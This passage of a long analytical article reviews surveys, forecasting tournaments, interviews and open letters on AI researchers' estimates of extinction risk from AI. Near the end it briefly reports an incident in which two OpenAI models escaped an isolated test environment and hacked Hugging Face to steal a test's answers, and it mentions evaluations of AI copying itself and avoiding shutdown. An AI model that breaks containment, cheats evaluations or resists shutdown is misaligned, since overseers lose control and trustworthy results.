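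The low response rate makes little difference to this result either. If researchers whose main worry was existential risk were only a third as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be almost 10%, which is still a small minority. The finding that extinction is not the main worry of most AI researchers is therefore more robust than the 5% median, which a modest bias in who replied could shift.

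Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". The share was about the same in universities and in industry, and a larger group worried about the alignment or control of future systems. She concludes that the language of existential risk has spread from a niche in Silicon Valley into the mainstream of AI, though such risk remains a small part of what researchers worry about.

### Priority is not probability

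A person's greatest worry depends on how likely an event is, but also on how bad it would be, how soon it might come, and how often the person encounters the subject. A homeowner may worry most about the heating bill and still think a fire is likely enough to insure against.

One researcher might put the probability of extinction at 5% but name misinformation as her greatest worry because she thinks AI is already filling the internet with falsehoods. Another might put the probability at only 0.5% but name extinction as their greatest worry because everyone's life is at stake. Only the second would count towards the 3% in the UCL survey, although the first thinks extinction is ten times as likely.

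Grace's survey asked the same population about both measures, and its results are evidence that how much researchers worry about a risk can differ from how likely they think it is. Respondents ranked an AI with badly set goals well below false information as a concern, much as the UCL answers would suggest, yet their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%. Those who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median, and they would be unlikely to name extinction as their greatest worry. UCL's 3% and Grace's 5% could therefore both be accurate for the same researchers.

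The 3% figure is evidence against the stronger claim that most AI researchers think human extinction is at least as likely as not. If they did, it would be very odd for so few to name it when asked what worried them most. But they could give extinction a 5% probability and still worry more about other things.

Asking researchers to rate every risk produces a more alarming picture than asking them to name a single worry. The 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study mentioned earlier, assessed each risk under two scenarios. MIT Sloan, whose researchers helped run the study, reports that the specialists judged catastrophic risks, including misalignment and AI-designed biological weapons, to be far above standard thresholds for what is tolerable. According to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), they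 also called AI a severe threat to national security and the financial sector. Some of the contrast with UCL comes from who took part, since these were specialists in AI risk. The format matters too, because they could call several risks intolerable, while the UCL question asked for only one worry.

### Do researchers see AI as a normal technology?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the answers that researchers tend to view AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

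One respondent, whose answer was categorized as malicious use, wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and blamed the people who deploy much less capable systems. More people complained about hype than about existential risk, and another 5.4% worried most that the public misunderstands AI. Many of these respondents seem to see the excitement about advanced AI as part of the problem, rather than simply ranking extinction second.

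In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. This makes it less clear that the profession thinks of AI as normal, although the team didn't define AGI and some respondents may have imagined something modest. A person can also expect very powerful AI and still worry most about its effect on jobs.

Beliefs about AGI partly explain what researchers worry about. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Only 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable worried most about hype, compared with 10% of the others. Yet those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so most of them evidently expected a powerful technology without being afraid of it.

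The paper also claims that the results support the idea from the sociology of science that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. But a wide range of worries across a profession doesn't show that any individual is uncertain, because each person could be confident about a different danger. On one question that allows a direct comparison, about the data that companies use to train AI, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with only 5% of the researchers. The public may have known less about the subject, but the result hardly suggests that researchers are less certain.

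O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already cause clear concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". There may be good reasons for this, such as the chance to learn from harms that have already happened, but the survey alone can't justify it. The number of people who worry about a danger is a poor guide to its size. For the same reason, researchers' fear of extinction isn't proof of the danger, though some campaigners treat it that way.

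### Benefits, risks and rules

The UCL respondents were generally positive about AI, and 87% said its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Tech Brew (2025), covering the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), divided that figure into 54% who saw more benefit and 33% who thought the two roughly equal. Another 9% saw more risk. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, 57% said the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 28% said the risks were greater.

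The 87% figure doesn't measure views on extinction risk. A question about the overall balance prompts people to consider what will probably happen more than an unlikely disaster. In Grace's survey, nearly half of the optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

UCL also gave respondents a list of possible harms, taken from the survey of the British public, and let them choose as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew, 77% chose misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime. The public had the same top three, but their fourth was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction. The two groups disagreed far more about AI's possible benefits, with 36% of the public thinking AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers.

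Many researchers who were optimistic about AI still wanted limits on the companies that develop it. Two-thirds said that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images, while more than 65% wanted whoever made the material to give explicit permission or be able to opt out. Researchers in industry and universities had similar opinions on this. A majority also thought that the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

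Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which broadly means that anyone can download and modify them. That preference fits poorly with a fear of losing control of AI, because nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. It fits better with worries about a few companies holding too much power, which 3.9% of respondents named as their greatest concern. The team didn't define "open source", so respondents may have supported different things.

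### Surveys by three other teams

Three surveys published in 2025 also asked AI researchers or experts for their opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the surveys' results, which include no estimates of the probability of extinction.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 of its members, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers who believe this have a reason to worry less about losing control of AI in the near future, but they may still expect another method to produce AGI. The finding is therefore consistent with the UCL survey, in which 51% considered AGI inevitable, since that question specified neither a method nor a date. When asked to choose between two aims for the field, 77% of the society's respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable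 balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. They might have chosen this because they fear extinction, or because they consider problems such as biased hiring software more pressing.

The Pew Research Center asked the public and 1,013 people it classed as AI experts how they felt about AI's effects on various parts of society and who should govern the technology. The experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

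Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with members of the public. They used a statistical method that sorts people into groups according to patterns in their answers about risks and benefits:

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
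| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was ambivalent, which Bao and her co-authors define as seeing both high risks and high benefits. This helps to interpret UCL's 87%, because scientists who think the benefits match or exceed the risks may still think the risks are high. Their answers to a question about the balance would not distinguish them from people who see little risk at all. The risks in Bao's study were social risks in general, so high perceived risk does not mean fear of extinction.

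Bao and her co-authors recommend that future surveys include open questions, as UCL's did. Open questions let researchers raise dangers that the organisers did not think of, but they don't measure how likely researchers think each danger is. A survey could find this out by asking the same people for their greatest worry, then for the probability of extinction and, separately, of permanent disempowerment.

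### Support for slowing down

The UCL answers date from 2024, and more recent surveys suggest greater unease. The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up its respondents' view of the technology as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In the November 2026 survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Sandle, reporting the results, described unease about the pace of development as "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners".

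Researchers who make up a majority for "slowing or stopping" may hold very different positions. One might want a few months' delay so that safety testing can catch up, and another might want a permanent ban. Their reasons may also differ, and can include concerns about jobs, cyberattacks or the power of a few companies.

Even among people who worry about extinction, support for a slowdown depends on more than how likely they think extinction is. By Gowers's reasoning, a researcher who puts the probability at 1% could favour a pause because so many lives are at stake. Another who puts it at 20% could oppose one because they expect less careful developers to carry on and take the lead.

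In the UCL survey, the greatest worry was the speed of AI development in only 1.6% of answers and a possible stall in progress in 1.0%. These figures can't serve as a baseline for the 2026 majority, because a researcher who favoured a slowdown in 2024 could still have written "misinformation" as their greatest worry.

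## Forecasting tournaments and interviews about expert disagreement

The surveys of AI researchers recorded existing opinions. Respondents answered alone, mostly within minutes, and had no reason to examine opposing arguments. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gave experts and superforecasters several months to debate and offered them money for being persuasive. The two groups disagreed about as much at the end as at the start.

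### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, while the other 15 studied long-run risks in general. The 172 questions ranged from the price of clean hydrogen in 2024 to the probability of human extinction by 2100.

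Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the Forecasting Research Institute could not simply pay participants for accuracy. It tried giving bonuses to those who wrote persuasive rationales and correctly predicted what the other participants would forecast. The medians below come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the discussion beneath it, and a later report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

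| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |

The table has no row for climate change because the organisers did not ask how likely it was to cause extinction. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* lists questions on AI, nuclear war and causes outside human control, but none on climate. The tournament's climate questions dealt with temperature, clean energy and carbon capture. Participants did estimate the risk of extinction from all causes, and if they were consistent, a median for climate change could not have exceeded 1% among the superforecasters or 6% among the experts.

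The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was nearly as large for extinction from nuclear war, at about seven to one. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so some of the gap probably comes from differences in how likely people think disasters are in general.

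Individual answers also varied widely, which the medians don't show. Seven participants put the probability of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

The experts were not representative of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risk, compared with 11%. One reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

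The format of the answers may also have affected the estimates. In Karger's experiment, which was part of the same project, members of the public gave drastically lower estimates when they were given examples such as lightning deaths. An institute employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, but the team had not tested them.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says the failure to converge is puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. It suggests that they instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since they would not face embarrassment over a wrong forecast for decades. In support, it reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's forecasts.

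Participants gave more mundane explanations. One recalled that superforecasters and experts began exchanging arguments only after months of work, when people were already making less effort. Another often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Fatigue could well explain why people didn't change their minds, but it doesn't explain why the same people made extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024.

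### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months, shared with dozens of other questions, might not have been enough to absorb them. The institute tested this idea in April and May 2023 with 22 people and a single topic.

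Eleven of the 22 participants were "sceptics", including nine superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended them as people who could explain the case for worry. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

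The central question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment would not count if billions of people lived on in prosperity, so the definition is narrower than the one in Grace's survey. These are the groups' medians:

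| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
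| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small change in forecasts on the central question had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The two groups agreed almost exactly on whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about what would follow and how soon. Sceptics expected AI to need physical abilities as well as intelligence before it could do such damage, thought it would be hard to kill people in remote places, and trusted society to respond to warnings. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the disagreement, because the groups also differed widely on how likely it was that 60% of humanity would die.

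Participants also had to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. The method uses the rule that a person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.41%. A question is a good crux when its two possible answers would lead a person to very different estimates and neither answer is almost certain.

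One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of roughly 5%. The two groups mostly expected different evidence to change their minds. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were about progress in alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds.

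These differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader thought this reliance on theory was unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if such an argument fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record, that is strong evidence against it.

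The label "sceptic" is slightly misleading, because the sceptics didn't dismiss the danger. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying justified the same policies as a 25% chance. They could have signed a statement calling for action alongside people whose estimates were two hundred times higher.

### How the early forecasts turned out

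The argument from a good record depends on whether that record extends to AI. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong ...*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 tournament questions to resolve. AI had progressed faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems achieved, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

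Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

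These results weaken the case for giving the superforecasters' views on AI special weight, but they don't show that the experts' views deserve it instead. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. The follow-up also suggests that faster progress would settle only part of the dispute. Its sceptics already expected very capable AI by 2100 and still put the probability of existential catastrophe at around one in a thousand. Faster progress does count against their belief that humans will remain the main force in the world until 2450.

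### Catastrophe forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Since June 2025 the institute has also run a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the survey as a way to map the full range of views about AI, which little earlier research had done systematically.

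In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity as in the tournament. Each expert answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

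| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Most people would survive the disaster these figures describe, so the same experts could not consistently give a higher probability of extinction by that route. The figures also show that two experts could agree exactly on the danger of AI at each speed and still give overall estimates several times apart, because they expect different speeds. Some panellists doubted that a disaster would reach the 10% threshold because they thought smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting first.

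Superforecasters on the panel no longer seem more sceptical about AI than the experts, as they did in 2022. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, while experts gave 62%. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a round that closed on 11 May 2026. Superforecasters who assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100 gave a median date of 2047, three years earlier than the experts. They had also raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer by about twice as much as the experts had. Part of the change may reflect a different mix of experts, since economists and policy specialists make up much of the panel, while the 2022 tournament recruited people who worked on existential risks.

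The forecasts can go out of date quickly. In the same round, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the round closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

In the survey mentioned earlier, Severin Field tried to find the beliefs behind such estimates. He emailed about 1,090 people, and roughly 10% replied. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of a safety programme in Cambridge. Two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry.

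Field used the language model Claude to extract AI researchers' main objections to worrying about AI from 42 interviews held by Vael Gates, then turned these objections into nine statements for respondents to rate. Respondents who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe, an outlook Field calls "AI as uncontrollable agent".

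These correlations show which opinions go together, not that experts divide neatly into two camps. At least a fifth of respondents both called catastrophic risks overstated and said technical researchers should be concerned about them. The closest the survey comes to a consensus is the 77% (78% in the abstract) who said technical researchers should be concerned. Agreement was high among safety researchers, academics and people in industry, but agreeing with that statement doesn't commit anyone to a particular probability of extinction.

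Field also measured how well respondents knew the ideas behind the case for worry. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency described earlier for systems with very different aims to seek resources and continued operation. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which is too low. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Still, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced systems, so many respondents accepted part of the idea without being familiar with the term.

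Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Some of these associations were weak. For example, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

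### Laboratories and universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025, about AI that can do AI research. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. If each generation of AI systems designed a better one faster than the last, the result could be an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid improvement that no longer needs people.

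Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants said it would make every other AI risk worse, and in 17 they feared it would move faster than people and institutions could adapt. Six worried that whoever automated AI research first could gain lasting power over everyone else. The team did not collect probabilities of extinction, so these 20 responses cannot be counted as forecasts of it.

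Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas, such as the difficulty of telling a good research idea from a mediocre one.

Participants offered several explanations for the split. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another fail as their systems improved. They also discussed these scenarios at work, encouraged by their leaders. A professor described scepticism as "a cultural thing in academia", and another participant said that talking about an intelligence explosion there could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that firm believers leave universities to join the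 companies, and that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

The sample is too small and too selective to show how common these views are. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to talk. The team had looked for researchers who had published on self-improving AI, attended workshops on related subjects, or been recommended by other participants, so it was unlikely to reach people who consider the whole subject foolish.

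The results from the institute's panel are a reason to doubt that a person's workplace matters so much. Over the panel's first three rounds, the team made 408 comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. However, just 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the average could easily obscure a distinctive view within those companies.

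### The view from a summit on existential security

The highest group estimates come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, before an invitation-only summit on existential security, 59 attendees gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine were 70% or higher.

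The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause, although most comments were about AI. The median also covers disempowerment as well as extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely. Another did not count losing control to AI as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future.

The organisers cautioned that people who attend such an event have probably already decided that the risks are worth devoting a career to. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had then given them influential memos to read. One of the organisers agreed that the guests were selected for their outlook but doubted that the memos had much effect, since many people had probably answered before reading them.

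Even this group did not treat misaligned AI as the most neglected danger. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. The group as a whole leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of the respondents who expected advanced AI later. They may have thought this problem already received a larger share of resources than the others, and could still have considered it the most dangerous.

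### Knowledge or self-selection

The gaps between these groups, like Field's correlations, could arise because learning the arguments makes people worry or because worried people are drawn to the subject. Field favours the first explanation and suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research.

An experiment can separate the two, and Field ran a small one. Respondents read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI, then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

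The institute's follow-up test was longer and did not randomly assign participants. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could summarise their opponents' case well, yet their median estimate changed by only 0.02 percentage points. This is evidence that people can understand the arguments and remain unconvinced. But the institute had picked these sceptics because they still gave low estimates after the tournament, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

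Self-selection affects who takes part, as shown by the summit's guest list, the tournament experts' ties to effective altruism, and the believers who leave universities for AI companies. This does not make the worried people wrong, and self-selection can result from knowledge. People who read the arguments and find them convincing may change career as a result, while those who disagree after reading them return to their own work and are not invited to summits on existential security.

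Grace's 2023 survey comes closer to including those people, because she invited respondents for their publications in AI and not for any interest in risk. Respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for the whole sample and 25% at the summit. If more thought accounts for the rise from 5% to 9%, most of the remaining gap to 25% probably comes from who attended the summit. This division is rough because the summit's question covered every cause and more than two years of AI progress separate the two surveys.

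## Public statements and warnings signed by AI experts

Open letters include only people who accept their text, while surveys and tournaments also include people who disagree. The best-known statements on the dangers of advanced AI date from May 2023, October 2025 and July 2026, and only the 2023 statement mentions extinction in the text people signed.

### The wording of the three statements

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" ought to be a priority for the whole world, alongside other large-scale dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Meta's leaders had not signed.

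A person who signs this sentence accepts that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing the risk deserves high priority. Schneier admitted days after signing that he didn't believe even that much. Signing doesn't commit anyone to a probability, a date or a law. The sentence also covers more than misaligned AI, because extinction caused by a virus that terrorists designed with an AI's help would also count as extinction "from AI".

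Climate change is missing from the sentence, although some of the signatories study it. "Such as" introduces examples, so the omission doesn't commit anyone to ranking climate change below AI. The press release's headline went further than the sentence. It put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had compared only how much priority the dangers deserve. Someone who thinks nuclear war is far more likely than AI to end humanity could sign without contradiction. The organisers kept the text short on purpose. In their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that they wanted to "open up discussion".

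The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports it. Extinction appears only in an introductory paragraph, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete.

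Signatories interpreted the request differently. Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*) and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban".

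The statement calls for superintelligence to be prohibited at least until experts agree that it would be safe, so a signatory need not believe that experts already agree on the danger. The institute's publicity was less careful. Its president, Max Tegmark, announced that "experts want to ban it", and the launch release described a "growing global consensus" that rushing ahead could be catastrophic. More than 71,000 people have signed, including a retired US admiral, evangelical leaders, actors and Prince Harry, so the total does not measure expert opinion.

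The first 1,171 people to sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) worked at frontier AI companies. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories think AI may soon automate AI research, and see "a real risk" that its abilities will then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work. The statement does not mention extinction.

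The letter followed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause".

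Some signatories added comments, which vary more than the text would suggest. Of the three quoted here, only Leo Gao of OpenAI treats human survival as the issue, writing, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to make it widely known that companies may need ways to coordinate. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and wanted more care over how AI enters society.

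| Statement | Who signed | Mention of extinction | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | AI scientists, company heads, other academics and public figures | In its only sentence | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | More than 71,000 people from many walks of life | Only in the introduction | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
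| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 AI company employees at first, about 1,400 by September | None | Develop tools that would make a slowdown possible |

### What a list of names can show

The 2023 statement shows that people inside the field also worry about extinction from AI. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading companies. These signatories know the technology well, and some see new systems before the public does.

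A list of signatories cannot show what share of experts agrees. If 1,171 people sign out of a workforce of 5,000, that is nearly a quarter, but out of 50,000 it is little more than 2%. Even if the total were known, it would be unclear why the others had not signed. They may disagree, may never have seen the letter, may worry about their jobs, or may want something stronger. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, complained in September 2026 that the companies' version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot". *Pacing the Frontier* could be too weak for someone who shares his view and too alarming for someone who expects no loss of control, so both might refuse to sign it.

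Adding the lists together would count some people twice. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed in both 2023 and 2025, and Amodei and the computer scientist Dawn Song signed in both 2023 and 2026. The lists are also poor evidence of a trend because the texts differ so much. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, while the chief scientist of its AI division signed the 2026 one. But the 2026 text didn't mention extinction, and Yann LeCun, the company's best-known sceptic, had left by then.

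Another difficulty is that the signatories' expertise may not cover every part of the risk. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks a risk down into a hazard, the people exposed to it and their vulnerability. AI researchers can judge whether a system could help someone design a deadly virus, but other sciences are needed to judge whether any virus could kill everyone. Benthall finds it strange that the warnings lead to alarm about AI more than to investment in epidemiology. The 2023 signatories included professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, which partly answers this objection, but the warnings of September 2026 came almost entirely from people who work on AI.

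### The warnings of September 2026

Concern inside the companies was already public by then. On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI systems would increasingly drive their own development and that this required extreme caution. Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026), he had spent about three years in AI research, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic.

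Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He was describing other people's beliefs, and "could" doesn't specify a probability. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his statement in the same series of posts that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which Nolan (2026) quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. If he is right about OpenAI, many of the people building AI don't hold this belief very firmly. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not explained what to do about the danger, though he did urge other researchers to "call for different conditions".

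Evan Hubinger replied within an hour and a half, agreeing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His estimate of more than 10% covers the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's. He later said he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

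Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He gave no probability. His wording includes outcomes other than extinction, much like the questions in Grace's survey, and Benthall asked what could be as bad as extinction.

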